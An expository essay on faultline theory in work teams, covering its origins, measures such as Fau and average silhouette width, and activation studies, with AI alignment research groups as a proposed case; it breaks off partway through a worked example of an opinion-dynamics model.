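# Demographic and disciplinary faultlines in growing research teams, with AI alignment groups as the test case

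## What a faultline is and how the idea arose

A faultline is a hypothetical line that could split a team into subgroups because several differences between its members coincide. The management scholars Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the idea in *Demographic Diversity and Faultlines* (1998), a theoretical article on the long-standing question of why mixing different kinds of people in a team sometimes helps the work and sometimes damages it. Counting the differences does little to predict which will happen. Lau and Murnighan proposed that the arrangement of the differences matters as well as their number. Age, sex, race and occupation can each divide a team, and they argued that trouble starts when these attributes all divide it into the same subgroups.

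### Two teams with the same mix of people

*The consequences of social category faultlines in high- and low-context cultures*, which compares bank teams in Brazil with bank teams in Germany, gives the example of two teams of four. Team 1 has two men aged 50 and two women aged 20. Team 2 has a man and a woman aged 50, and a man and a woman aged 20. Both teams have the same mix of ages and the same mix of genders, so their diversity figures would be identical. But Team 1 has an obvious division between older men and younger women, while Team 2 has no such division because each age group includes a man and a woman.

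We can measure the difference by counting matches among the six pairs that four people form. In Team 1, two pairs match on both age and sex, and the other four match on neither. In Team 2, four pairs match on exactly one attribute, and two match on neither. Both teams have four matches in total, but Team 1's are concentrated in two pairs while Team 2's are spread across four, so each member of Team 2 has something in common with two of their three colleagues.

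Lau and Murnighan's table shows the same contrast with four attributes instead of two. Its Groups 3 and 4 are equally diverse, but Group 3 has a strong faultline because all four attributes line up along a single split. Group 4's faultline is weak, and the table lists four possible splits for it, with only one attribute lining up along each. Four people can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so if all four attributes divide the team evenly, at least two must share a split. The count of four is therefore slightly too high, but Group 4's faultline is still weaker than Group 3's. In an interview for CUHK Business School's *When Diversity Becomes a Problem*, Lau described a team like Group 3, with two Hispanic women in their twenties who work as secretaries and two African American men in their fifties who work as accountants.

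The usual measures of diversity cannot tell such teams apart. A standard one for categories such as sex or occupation is Blau's index:

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of the team that falls in category i. A team of one sex scores 1 − 1² = 0. Two men and two women score 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Four people from four different disciplines score 1 − (4 × 0.25²) = 0.75. The score is the chance that two random draws from the team, with replacement, produce people from different categories.

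That is a good measure of how mixed a team is on one attribute, but researchers compute it for one attribute at a time. Teams 1 and 2 both score 0.5 on sex and 0.5 on age (treating the ages as two categories), and adding or averaging those scores cannot show that the men in Team 1 are the older members. Shaw, in *The development and analysis of a measure of group faultlines*, made the general point that faultlines result from the pattern of attributes among members as well as their dispersion, and that an index of dispersion does not capture them.

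The index is named after the sociologist Peter Blau, whose broader theory did deal with the pattern. In a 1977 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, he distinguished intersecting differences, which push people into contact across group boundaries, from consolidated differences, which impede it. Blau and Schwartz tested the theory on the 125 largest US metropolitan areas in *Crosscutting social circles*.

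*In the Short Term We Divide, in the Long Term We Unite* (Mäs, Flache and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea back to Georg Simmel in 1908 and a 1920 textbook by Edward Ross, and then through anthropologists who wanted to know what held stateless societies together. Ross imagined a town with tension between Christians and Jews. He reasoned that a second quarrel, between employers and workers, should ease the religious one, because employers of both faiths would discover a shared interest, and so would workers of both faiths. But where all the employers are white and all the workers black, each antagonism strengthens the other. Lau and Murnighan applied this idea to teams with a task to do, and asked when a faultline would divide them.

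### What makes a faultline strong

In the 1998 theory, a faultline's strength depends on how many attributes members can notice in one another, how closely those attributes align, and, as a consequence, how many internally similar subgroups the team could split into. When more attributes align, the potential subgroups are fewer and more uniform. A cross-cutting attribute weakens the faultline because it gives people on opposite sides something in common.

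A faultline can split a team cleanly even when it rests on only one attribute. *Subgroup Splits in Diverse Work Teams* (Tiede, Schultheis and Meyer, 2021) describes four lawyers, all American women who studied at Harvard. Two are 30, and the others are 58 and 61, so they differ only in age. This faultline is weak if strength means the number of attributes behind the split, but nearly perfect if it means how much of the team's variety a single split captures. Anyone who writes a formula for faultline strength has to decide which of these matters more.

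Lau and Murnighan expected strong faultlines to be most likely at moderate levels of diversity. A team of near-identical people has nothing to split along, and if every member differs from every other on every attribute, nobody has a natural ally with whom to form a subgroup. At moderate diversity, members differ enough to divide the team, but some are similar enough to band together. A study that tests only for a straight-line relationship between diversity and conflict could therefore find none, and miss a real one in which conflict rises and then falls as diversity increases.

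### Why people would divide along it

Two ideas from social psychology do most of the work here, and they are easy to run together.

Social categorisation means sorting oneself and others into groups, such as engineers and managers or veterans and newcomers. Tiede and colleagues describe the two theories behind it. According to self-categorisation theory, people place themselves in categories partly for self-esteem, and count those who seem most like them as part of the in-group. According to social identity theory, they then judge members of the out-group less favourably. People are most likely to use a category when the differences between two sets of people are large compared with the differences within each set. In Team 1 there are no differences within each half. If you divide Team 2 by age, each half still contains a man and a woman, so age accounts for much less of the visible difference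 among members.

Attraction to similar people operates between two individuals, who find each other easier to talk to because they share a background. It doesn't require them to sort people into categories. In a network of contacts, it appears as homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people. Once attributes coincide, attraction alone will produce clusters, even among people who are unaware that they belong to one.

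Mäs and colleagues reconstruct Lau and Murnighan's argument for how a faultline divides a team. Members of a new team have to work out what their task is and how to do it, and they discuss this mostly with people like themselves. They hear arguments for the view their cluster already favours, including some that are new to them, and so become more confident and more extreme. They seldom hear arguments for the other view. Two clusters that began with a slight difference of opinion can end up at opposite extremes, and the disagreement then turns into friction between people.

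Working through the steps, Mäs and colleagues found two conditions that the 1998 article had left unstated. First, opinions must already correlate with the attributes before anyone starts talking. If the older men and the younger women of Team 1 hold the same spread of views about the job, talking among themselves will not drive the two halves apart. Second, homophily must be strong enough, and the way the work is organised can override it, because people whose tasks depend on one another have to talk to dissimilar colleagues. A strong faultline should therefore do little harm through this process in a team whose members start with no related disagreement or cannot avoid working together.

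### From a possible split to an actual one

A faultline does not make a split inevitable, and the geological metaphor was meant to convey that. A fault in the earth's crust can stay inactive for a very long time until some force moves it. In a team, that force is an event or a topic. Lau gives the example of a workplace where the faultline is age, and a discussion of retirement packages suddenly makes people aware of their ages when they had never thought much about them before.

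The 1998 article makes three propositions about this step. The first is that subgroups are more likely to form along a faultline when the team's task bears on the attributes that make it up. The second is that subgroups that form early in a team's life tend to last, so the sides in later disputes are already set. The third is that a faultline should weaken if nothing activates it early on, because members come to know one another as individuals and rely less on what they could see on the first day.

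The metaphor fails most plainly on this last proposition, because strain builds up along a locked geological fault while it is quiet, but Lau and Murnighan expected a quiet faultline in a team to weaken. A team's faultline also works largely through what members believe about one another, so learning about it can change how they behave, which has no parallel in rock. And a geological fault stays in place, while the divide in a team may shift when the topic changes from pensions to parental leave. Lau's later remarks don't quite fit the proposition that quiet faultlines fade. She told CUHK Business School that the issues may go unnoticed "for many, many years" and that a trigger can then shake the group. The theory leaves fairly open whether a long quiet spell makes a team safer.

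There is also reason to doubt that faultline divisions persist. Mäs and colleagues built a computer model of how opinions change in a team, based on Lau and Murnighan's assumptions. Teams with strong faultlines polarised at first, but the subgroups later converged if some members shared at least one attribute with the other side and could carry arguments across. Teams with strong faultlines could even reach a stable consensus sooner than teams with weak ones, which would be hard to guess from the 1998 article. Each subgroup settled its internal differences quickly, and the bridging members then drew the subgroups together. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and real teams may behave differently. Two of the assumptions are especially important here. The model needs bridging members, and a team whose attributes coincide perfectly, such as Team 1, has none. It also assumes fixed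 membership, whereas a growing team keeps adding members.

*The faultline activation process and the effects of activated faultlines* (Jehn and Bezrukova, 2010) introduced separate terms for possible and actual splits in a team. A dormant faultline is one that a researcher can compute from members' attributes, whether or not anyone in the team notices it. The faultline is activated when the members themselves perceive the subgroups.

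Lau offers dormancy as one reason why studies of diversity have reached such inconsistent results. This is plausible, but on its own it can't be tested, because any harmful split can be attributed to a faultline and any harmless one to dormancy. To test it, researchers must measure perceived subgroups separately from attributes. Enough studies have since done so that Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues (2024) could pool the results in *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature*. They concluded that the harm from dormant faultlines depends on whether they are activated.

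The two measurements do not always match. Tiede and colleagues point out that age, sex or length of service may not matter to a particular team's members, who might instead divide by skill or personality. A researcher who computed the faultline from personnel records would then identify the wrong one.

### The opposite expectation

A separate line of thought holds that differences can also benefit a team. People with different training and experience know different things, so a diverse team has more knowledge to draw on and fewer shared blind spots. When it has to estimate something, its members' errors are also more likely to cancel out. These benefits depend on information elaboration, in which members exchange, discuss and combine what they know.

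These expectations are compatible. In the categorisation-elaboration model, a widely used framework in this field, both processes operate in the same team and have opposite effects. A faultline could shift the balance between them because it makes categories more obvious and separates people who know different things. However, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, mention a suggestion that some difficulty in communicating may improve a discussion, since people who can't assume that others share their premises have to spell them out.

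Individual studies support whichever side one likes. Wallrich and colleagues cite one study that associated ethnic diversity with better performance in US federal agencies, and another that associated it with worse. They then pooled 2,638 effect sizes from 615 reports. The average correlation between diversity and team performance was 0.024, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship. That is statistically distinguishable from zero and accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in performance. By type of diversity the averages were:

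| Type of diversity | Examples | Average correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Age, sex, nationality | 0.014 |
| Cognitive | Education, personality, values | 0.020 |
| Job-related | Function, length of service | 0.042 |

Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of true correlations between diversity and team performance lie between about −0.17 and 0.22, so diversity goes with noticeably better performance in some settings and noticeably worse performance in others. An unmeasured factor, such as how the differences are arranged within a team, could explain this spread, but so could many other things. Wallrich and colleagues tested many possible explanations, from the complexity of the task to national culture, but not whether differences on one attribute coincided with differences on another. Nearly half of their studies concerned management teams, mostly at the very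 top of companies, which are quite different from research groups.

Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, in *It's about the process, not the product*, used 406 effects from 38,304 teams to test how diversity relates to social categorisation and information elaboration. Demographic diversity, such as differences in age and sex, went with more social categorisation, the expected drawback, but they found no support for a link with information elaboration, the expected benefit. This is weaker evidence against the optimists than it looks, because their argument was about what people know, and age and sex are poor guides to that. Differences in training are a better test, and they matter most in a research team.

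### The question for AI alignment groups

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Three kinds of work within it matter here. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how advanced AI could be made to pursue intended goals, and it includes agent foundations, the study of what goals and decisions are for an idealised agent. Researchers in all three also have a threat model, an account of the steps by which an AI system would come to cause serious harm. None of the evidence above is about alignment researchers, so applying it to them is an inference from other kinds of team. If the people who do one kind of work also share a discipline and a threat model, and work mostly with one another, they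 form a camp, and the field looks like Team 1. If threat models cut across the kinds of work, it looks more like Team 2. Which of these is closer to the truth, and how does any such division affect researchers' ability to coordinate?

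## How faultline strength is measured

Lau and Murnighan described strong and weak faultlines but gave no formula for telling them apart. Thatcher, Jehn and Zanutto (2003) supplied one, called Fau, in *Cracks in Diversity Research* and tried it on 79 groups. Fau is the largest share of the variation among a team's members that any single split into two subgroups can account for. It had become the most commonly used measure by 2018, when Bahmani, Semnani-Azad and colleagues compared it with its main alternatives in *Team Faultline Measures*.

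To compute it, the analyst writes each member's attributes as numbers and takes one split at a time. For a split g:

Fau(g) = [ Σⱼ Σₖ nₖ (x̄ⱼₖ − x̄ⱼ)² ] ÷ [ Σⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢⱼₖ − x̄ⱼ)² ]

Here j stands for an attribute, k for one of the two subgroups and i for a member of that subgroup. The member's value on the attribute is xᵢⱼₖ, the subgroup's average is x̄ⱼₖ and the whole team's average is x̄ⱼ. The subgroup has nₖ members.

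The denominator, the total sum of squares, adds up the squared gaps between each member and the team average over all attributes. The numerator, the between-subgroup sum of squares, does the same after replacing each member's value with their subgroup's average, so it captures only differences between subgroups. If the members of each subgroup are identical, the replacement changes nothing and the ratio is 1. The team's Fau is the highest ratio that any split produces.

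### Four researchers and three attributes

Suppose we know three things about each member of a four-person research group: whether they trained in mathematics (0) or engineering (1), whether they are an older hire (0) or a newer one (1), and whether they sit in office A (0) or office B (1).

In the aligned team, all three attributes coincide. Two older mathematicians sit in office A (both 000), and two newer engineers sit in office B (both 111). The crossed team has one person each of types 000, 011, 101 and 110, so each discipline has an older and a newer hire, and each office has a mathematician and an engineer.

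Both teams have two people on each side of every attribute, so every average is 0.5 and everyone is 0.5 away from it. Each attribute therefore contributes 4 × 0.5² = 1 to the total sum of squares, and the three attributes together give both teams a denominator of 3.

If the aligned team is split into mathematicians and engineers, one subgroup averages 0 and the other averages 1 on every attribute. Each attribute therefore contributes 2 × (0 − 0.5)² + 2 × (1 − 0.5)² = 1. The three attributes together contribute 3, so Fau is 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00.

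When the crossed team is split the same way, training still contributes 1. But the mathematicians and the engineers each include one older and one newer hire. Both subgroups average 0.5 on hiring date, so hiring date contributes nothing. Office contributes nothing for the same reason. The ratio is 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33, and splitting by hiring date or office gives the same result.

The four remaining splits each separate one person from the other three. The older mathematician in office A has a 0 on every attribute, while the other three people average 2/3 on each. Each attribute contributes 1 × (0 − 1/2)² + 3 × (2/3 − 1/2)² = 1/3, and the three contributions add up to 1. This split therefore also scores 0.33, as do the other three one-person splits, so the crossed team has no best place to divide.

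In a team of n people who are not all identical, Fau cannot fall below 1/(n − 1). This is the average score of the one-person splits, and Fau is the maximum across all splits, so it can't be lower than that average. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.33 for a team of four and 0.05 for a team of twenty. Only a large team can score close to 0, which Bahmani and colleagues describe as the bottom of the scale, meaning no faultline.

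Chance alone also produces fairly high scores in small teams. If three attributes each divide four people two against two, independently and at random, the average Fau is 0.63, and one team in nine has the maximum score of 1.00. A raw score therefore means little without comparison to the scores expected by chance for a team of that size.

The four lawyers who differ only in age have a Fau of 0.99, because the formula does not account for the number of attributes behind a split. Meyer, Rico and colleagues (2014) called for further theory that accounts for the number of aligned attributes in their review and measurement guide, *Faultlines and subgroups*.

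### How many splits there are

A team of n people can be split into two groups in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways. Each person can go to either side, which gives 2^n assignments. Swapping the two sides gives the same split, so we halve that number, then subtract one for the case where everybody is on the same side. A team of four has 7 splits and a team of twenty has 524,287, which a computer can score quickly.

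Some of these splits separate one person from the rest of the team, which makes them odd candidates for a faultline. *Examples of faultline scores for two teams*, a worked appendix, includes an academic team with a white professor, two white members at master's level and an Asian postdoc. Its Fau of 0.70 comes from separating the postdoc from everyone else. One person may well feel isolated, but can't form a subgroup alone. In *Do faultlines hurt or help*, Bezrukova, Jehn and colleagues (2005) therefore ignored splits that leave anyone alone, which cut the score of their own four-person example from 0.573 to 0.400. Under that rule, the postdoc's team would drop to 0.43. The other team in the appendix, which scores 0.44 by dividing into two pairs, would then have the stronger faultline.

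Fau only works as a measure because it fixes the number of subgroups at two. Bahargam, Golshan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Team-Formation Algorithm for Faultline Minimization* that if any number is allowed, the formula gives its best score to the arrangement in which every member is a subgroup of one. In the crossed team, that arrangement scores 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00, the same as the aligned team's split. Allowing any number of subgroups would also take too much computing. Twenty people can be arranged in about 5.2 × 10¹³ ways, and a machine that scored a million of them every second would need about twenty months.

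### Finding the number of subgroups

Bertolt Meyer and Andreas Glenz proposed a way around this in 2013. They used the average silhouette width, an index that Peter Rousseeuw had published in 1987 and that statisticians often use to estimate how many clusters a set of data contains. Each member i gets a silhouette:

s(i) = (bᵢ − aᵢ) ÷ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the member's average distance from the others in their own subgroup, and bᵢ is their average distance from the members of the nearest other subgroup. The distance between two people is usually the square root of the sum of their squared differences on all attributes. A member's silhouette is near 1 if they fit well in their subgroup and negative if they are closer, on average, to another subgroup. By convention, a member alone in a subgroup gets 0, which removes the reward for splitting a team into individuals.

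Bahargam and colleagues describe a three-step procedure. The first step puts each member in a separate cluster, then repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until one remains. Doing this under two different merging rules gives 2n candidate divisions for n people. The second step computes the average silhouette for each candidate. The third tries moving individuals between subgroups, keeps the move that raises the average most, and repeats until no move raises it. The highest average is the team's faultline strength, and the division that produced it gives the number of subgroups and their members.

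This shortcut may miss the best division, since twenty people yield 40 starting points out of 5.2 × 10¹³ possible divisions. The third step also raises a statistical question, because an index that works well for comparing finished clusterings may not be a good one to maximise directly. Batool and Hennig (2019) were still testing that with simulations six years later, in *Clustering with the Average Silhouette Width*.

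In the aligned team, each person is at distance 0 from their partner and √3 from the other pair, so every silhouette is 1. In the crossed team, any two people differ on exactly two attributes, so every distance is √2 and no grouping gives anyone a silhouette above 0. The crossed team therefore scores 0, which is easier to interpret than Fau's 0.33.

The two methods diverge most when a team has three natural subgroups. Glenz, Dilba and Meyer (2023), in the documentation for their faultline software, describe a team of six: two women aged 22 and 23 of ethnicity A, two men aged 39 and 42 of ethnicity B, and two men aged 51 and 57 of ethnicity C. The silhouette method finds the three pairs and gives the team a score of 0.81. Fau has to group the four men together and gives a score of 0.77, although a division into three pairs would account for 98% of the variation. Glenz and colleagues advise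 against using Fau wherever more than two subgroups are possible. Their advice applies to an alignment group that does interpretability, evaluations and theory, because it could form three subgroups.

Their other six-person team mixes ages, genders and ethnicities without a clear pattern, and it scores 0.33 on the silhouette method and 0.55 on Fau. One member, a 33-year-old woman, has a silhouette of −0.10 in the subgroup the program assigns her to. That detail may be more useful to a manager than the team's overall score, because someone who fits loosely into a subgroup may be able to talk to both subgroups.

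Other measures suit narrower purposes. Shaw's measure works only with categories, so the analyst has to divide age into bands. In the software's example, the men of 39 and 42 then fall into different bands although they are three years apart. Lawrence and Zyphur (2011), in *Identifying Organizational Faultlines with Latent Class Cluster Analysis*, objected that the usual measures could handle only small groups and two or three attributes. They proposed a statistical model that infers hidden classes of people from the data. The model needs many people, though, and it returned no score for either of the six-person teams.

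### How far apart the subgroups are

Two 20-year-olds working with two 25-year-olds have a Fau of 1.00 on age. Replace the 25-year-olds with 50-year-olds and it is still 1.00. Bezrukova and colleagues proposed measuring the gap as well, and called it faultline distance. For a split into subgroups 1 and 2:

D = √ Σⱼ (x̄ⱼ₁ − x̄ⱼ₂)²

The distance D is the straight-line distance between the two subgroups' averages. For the two teams compared on age alone, D is 5 years in one and 30 years in the other. In the aligned team of researchers, the subgroup averages differ by 1 on each of three attributes, so D is √3, or about 1.73. In the crossed team, splitting by training gives a D of 1.00.

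Some later studies multiplied Fau by distance to get a single score. Glenz and colleagues discourage this, arguing that distance is already part of Fau and adds no information. They are right that Fau includes distance, since for a two-way split the between-subgroup sum of squares is D² multiplied by n₁n₂/n. But Fau then divides by the total sum of squares, which removes the effect of the team's overall spread, so it cannot separate the 25-year-olds from the 50-year-olds. Multiplying by distance restores that effect. In the 76 company workgroups that Bezrukova and colleagues studied, strength and distance were far from interchangeable, correlating at only 0.49 for faultlines based on age and gender and 0.30 for those based on education and length of service.

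The product is still a poor measure because it mixes two quantities that an analyst could report separately, and because it depends on the units. For the team of three pairs it is 19.2, and almost all of that comes from the 25-year gap in average age between the women and the men, which enters the calculation in years.

### Choices that change the answer

In a real study, researchers have to choose the attributes that the worked example took as given. Bezrukova and colleagues chose theirs partly because the company's records contained them. They computed one Fau score from age and gender, which could produce identity-based subgroups held together by a shared social identity, and another from education and length of service, which could produce knowledge-based subgroups held together by shared training or expertise. The two scores were almost uncorrelated across the 76 workgroups, with a correlation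 of −0.05.

Adding a single attribute can change a score considerably. Suppose the analyst of the crossed team also records what each person works on, and both mathematicians do theory while both engineers do evaluations. The total sum of squares rises to 4, the split by training now accounts for 2 of it, and Fau rises from 0.33 to 0.50. In the aligned team, suppose the new attribute is which of two threat models each person believes, and each pair contains one believer in each. Because this attribute is cross-cutting, the best split accounts for 3 of the total of 4, and Fau falls from 1.00 to 0.75.

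Reweighting has a similar effect. If an analyst coding the crossed team decides that a difference in training matters twice as much as the others, engineers get a 2 instead of a 1. The formula squares the differences, so training now contributes 4, the total is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and Fau is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67.

| Team | Fau | Average silhouette width | Faultline distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
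| Aligned, with cross-cutting threat models added | 0.75 | 0.46 | 1.73 |
| Crossed | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Crossed, with kind of work added | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.41 |
| Crossed, with training counted double | 0.67 | 0.37 | 2.00 |

The crossed team's distances are for the split by training. The team itself does not change between the last three rows. The aligned team's distance also stays at 1.73 when the cross-cutting attribute is added, so distance alone does not show that members on opposite sides of the divide now have something in common.

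Yes/no attributes share a scale, but to include age, the analyst has to decide how many years equal a difference in gender. Analysts usually treat ten years as equal to a difference in gender or ethnicity, weights that Glenz and colleagues call apparently arbitrary. They recommend dividing each numerical attribute by its standard deviation instead, although team members may not perceive age differences that way. When they apply this rule to their jumbled team of six, the silhouette score barely moves, from 0.33 to 0.34, but the subgroups change from three and three to four and two. A study that reported only the score would miss this change. The rule is also hard to apply to a threat model, which has no obvious standard deviation.

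Correlated attributes raise another difficulty. If a group fills office A before it opens office B, hiring date and office are arguably one fact counted twice. Meyer and Glenz suggested correcting for this with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences that the correlation between attributes predicts. In the software's example, age and length of service correlate at 0.82. Using those two attributes alone, the team of three pairs scores 0.78 without the correction and 0.34 with it, which puts it below the jumbled team's 0.47. The correction makes sense when two attributes are nearly the same thing. Otherwise it risks discarding the overlap that makes a faultline, since people notice that their colleagues are both younger and newer even when one difference predicts the other.

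Bahmani and colleagues tested whether any set of weights predicts the subgroups that people notice. They had 97 students prepare for a negotiation in teams of four and then say whether their team had split. With the customary weights, none of the three measures predicted perceived splitting. When age counted ten times as much as gender and ethnicity, a higher Fau went with more perceived splitting, while a higher silhouette score went with less. I would not read much into these directions or use them to choose weights, because nearly all the students were within a few years of 21 and several standardised coefficients were larger than 2, which usually means that the predictors in a regression are strongly correlated.

 

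One remedy is to find out which attributes matter to team members before computing faultline strength. *The consequences of nationality and educational faultlines for project teams* recommends this, noting that earlier studies typically treated every attribute as equally important. This makes the computed faultline more realistic, but if the analyst chooses attributes because members already notice them, the score can no longer be used as an independent test of whether dormant faultlines become activated.

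The formula may find a faultline that nobody in the team perceives. In a meta-analysis by Thatcher and colleagues, computed faultlines matched perceived ones more closely when they were based on demographic attributes. The match may therefore be weaker in alignment groups, where the attributes of most interest are training, kind of work and threat model. A newcomer can guess a colleague's age within minutes, but may take months to learn what that colleague thinks will go wrong with AI. Even if a group had a Fau of 1.00 on these non-demographic attributes, meaning it could divide cleanly, its members might not see the division.

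## How a potential split becomes an active one

In faultline theory, a split begins when an event makes the shared attributes relevant and members start to see one another as members of subgroups rather than as individuals. They then talk more with their own side and trust it more, and the two sides' opinions move apart. Researchers have mostly studied the early steps with surveys and the last one with computer simulations. None of the studies below followed a team through the whole sequence or involved alignment researchers.

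### What makes members notice the line

The effect of a trigger such as a discussion of pensions could fade once the meeting ends. Jehn and Bezrukova studied entitlement, a person's sense of what they deserve, which can be a much longer-lasting trigger. They proposed that a group's "entitlement configuration", the way these feelings are distributed among its members, can activate a dormant faultline.

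Suppose the older mathematicians in a research group expect priority for the computing budget because they joined earlier, while the newer engineers expect it because they run the experiments. Each claim rests on something one side shares, so every argument about the budget reminds people which side they are on. If the people who felt most deserving were spread across both sides, these arguments would be less likely to split the group along the faultline.

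In the first of three studies, Jehn and Bezrukova validated a questionnaire measuring activated faultlines and examined how its scores related to other group processes. They tested their hypotheses in the other two. Groups with activated faultlines were more likely to form coalitions than groups whose faultlines stayed dormant. They also had more conflict, lower satisfaction and worse performance. The comparison groups had faultlines too, so having a faultline is unlikely to explain these differences by itself. Activated faultlines were less likely to lead to coalitions and conflict when members identified strongly with the whole workgroup.

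The researchers assigned students to the groups, which allowed good control over the attributes. But students in a temporary group have much less to feel entitled to than colleagues who compete for promotion.

In *Fuse or Fracture?* (2017), Spoelma and Ellis found that an external threat weakened the effect of activated identity-based faultlines on team creativity. A plausible reason is that a threat to the whole team gives both subgroups the same problem to solve.

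The surrounding culture may also matter. *The consequences of social category faultlines in high- and low-context cultures* covered 282 employees in 54 bank teams. Stronger faultlines based on age and gender were associated with more disagreement about the work in Germany, where people tend to voice criticism directly, but not in Brazil, where they tend to avoid open confrontation. The Brazilian teams may have had the same differences of opinion but kept quiet about them. The data also came from only one bank in each country, so the effects of country and employer are hard to separate.

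### Seeing subgroups where the formula finds none

Tiede and colleagues found almost no relationship between the strength of a team's computed faultline and the subgroups its members perceived (a correlation of 0.06). They surveyed 105 people from 48 teams in business, public service, policing and volunteering, and computed each team's faultline from gender, age and education using the average silhouette width. If dormant faultlines regularly became active, teams with stronger computed faultlines should have reported more subgroups.

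They also asked how strongly people identified with their team and, nine or ten weeks later, how emotionally exhausted they were by their work. People who saw more subgroups identified less with the team, and those who identified less were more exhausted later. The computed faultline did not predict exhaustion, but members of teams with stronger faultlines identified *more* with the whole team, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Tiede and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy belonging to a clearly distinguishable subgroup, but acknowledge that this does not explain why members felt closer to the team as a whole.

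The exhaustion result is weaker than it first appears. Perceived subgroups and exhaustion had a correlation of −0.04, so people who saw more subgroups were not more exhausted overall. The analysis links the two only indirectly, through team identification. The same questionnaire measured both perceived subgroups and identification, so people who already felt detached from their team may have been quicker to notice cliques. Teams had 5.8 members on average, but only 2.2 per team took part.

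The study's questions also do not cleanly separate the step in which members see subgroups from the step in which their conversations divide along the faultline. One item was "Often, the same conversation groups form within my team", and another was about subgroups whose members get along well. People in a friendly team could agree with both. The items measure who talks to whom as much as any sense of "us" and "them".

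Beliefs about diversity may help explain why computed and perceived subgroups often fail to match. Tiede and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the computed subgroups affected the perceived ones only among people with less favourable beliefs about diversity. Members of the same team could therefore disagree about whether it is split into subgroups.

### From subgroups to a contest over status

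Once members see subgroups, they can compare how each is doing. In *Structuring Reality through the Faultlines Lens*, Antino, Rico and Thatcher (2018) argue that these comparisons tend to produce a sense of unfairness, which can happen in two ways.

In some teams, all the attributes that carry prestige fall on one side. The other side may see this ranking as illegitimate, especially if it rests on a stereotype about women or newcomers. In other teams, each side has both high-status and low-status attributes. Antino and colleagues imagine a team in which the women are long-serving and the men are new, with engineers and administrative assistants on both sides. Nobody can easily say which subgroup ranks higher, so both can feel undervalued.

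Members may try to raise or defend their own side's standing. Antino and colleagues call this status conflict and distinguish it from disagreement about the work and from personal friction. One side gains standing only if the other loses it, which makes compromise difficult. The contest also takes time away from the task.

The researchers tested the argument on 271 employees in 41 teams at a Spanish organisation that provides psychological services and social rehabilitation. They collected data in four waves, six weeks apart:

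1. Members reported whether their team had split by education, gender, length of service or age.
2. They rated how fairly teammates treated one another.
3. They reported conflicts over status.
4. Supervisors rated the team's performance.

Activated faultlines correlated with perceived fairness at −0.55, with status conflict at 0.49 and with performance at −0.48. The analysis supported the proposed sequence: activated faultlines go with less perceived fairness, then more status conflict, then worse performance. This held after the researchers controlled for other kinds of conflict, team size and overall diversity. In teams with clear roles and procedures, the path from activated faultlines through unfairness to status conflict was not clearly different from zero.

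These correlations are strong, but the study's limitations make the sequence less certain. Antino and colleagues measured each variable only once, so they could not check whether members were more likely to notice subgroups if their team already felt unfair. They estimated that the path through fairness and status conflict accounted for 29% of the total effect on performance, but the confidence interval ran from 6% to 166%. They also dropped 25 of the organisation's 66 teams because of missing responses.

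They measured activation by multiplying, for each of four attributes, the computed strength of the faultline by members' agreement that the team had split on that attribute, and then averaging the results. A high score therefore requires both, which fits the definition of an activated faultline. But the correlations could come entirely from members' perceptions, as the results of Tiede and colleagues give reason to suspect.

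Most members did not think their team had split. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the averages were 2.05 for education, 1.87 for length of service, 1.36 for age and 1.31 for gender. The study mostly compares teams that saw no division with teams that saw a slight one. Still, education scored highest, which is relevant to research groups, where training is one of the main differences between people.

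### A model of how opinions move apart

Lau and Murnighan's account of how opinions polarise works only if the two sides already disagree a little. Andreas Flache and Michael Mäs used a simulation to test whether a faultline could produce a split without that initial disagreement. They introduced the simulation in *Why do faultlines matter?* (2008), and set out its equations and extended it in *How to get the timing right* (2008).

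Each simulated team member has D fixed attributes, such as sex or discipline, and K opinions about the work. A fixed attribute is either −1 or +1 and never changes. An opinion can take any value from −1 to +1 and does change. Each member i also has a weight for every other member j, which is positive if i likes j and negative if i dislikes j:

wᵢⱼ = 1 − [ Σₘ |fᵢₘ − fⱼₘ| + Σₖ |oᵢₖ − oⱼₖ| ] ÷ (D + K)

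Here fᵢₘ is i's value on attribute m, and oᵢₖ is i's opinion on issue k. The fraction is the average distance between the two people across all their attributes and opinions, and ranges from 0 to 2. The weight is therefore 1 for identical people, 0 for people halfway to being complete opposites, and −1 for complete opposites. Attributes and opinions count equally, so two people with very different backgrounds can still like each other if they agree on enough issues.

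The weights then determine how opinions change:

Δoᵢₖ = [ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (oⱼₖ − oᵢₖ) ] ÷ 2C

C is the number of people i is in contact with. The term for j pulls i's opinion towards j's if i likes j, and pushes it away if i dislikes j. Flache and Mäs call the push "rejection", and other researchers usually call it "negative influence".

A final adjustment slows the change near the ends of the scale and stops opinions from going past them:

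new oᵢₖ = oᵢₖ + Δoᵢₖ (1 − oᵢₖ) if Δoᵢₖ is positive

new oᵢₖ = oᵢₖ + Δoᵢₖ (1 + oᵢₖ) otherwise

At each step, the program picks one member at random and updates either all of that member's weights or all of their opinions, with equal probability. In a team of N people, N such steps make one iteration.

### One update by hand

In the aligned team of four researchers from the previous section, the two mathematicians differ from the two engineers on all three attributes. Suppose the team has three issues to settle and, to keep the arithmetic short, each person's opinion has the same value on all three. One mathematician and one engineer are at 0.2, and the other two are at −0.2. Both subgroups average 0, so opinions and attributes are uncorrelated.

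The next step is to update the mathematician at 0.2. Each attribute is either −1 or +1, so a difference on one attribute counts as 2. Each engineer differs from the mathematician on three attributes, which makes the distance 6 before opinions are counted.

| Colleague | Opinion | Weight | Weight × opinion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
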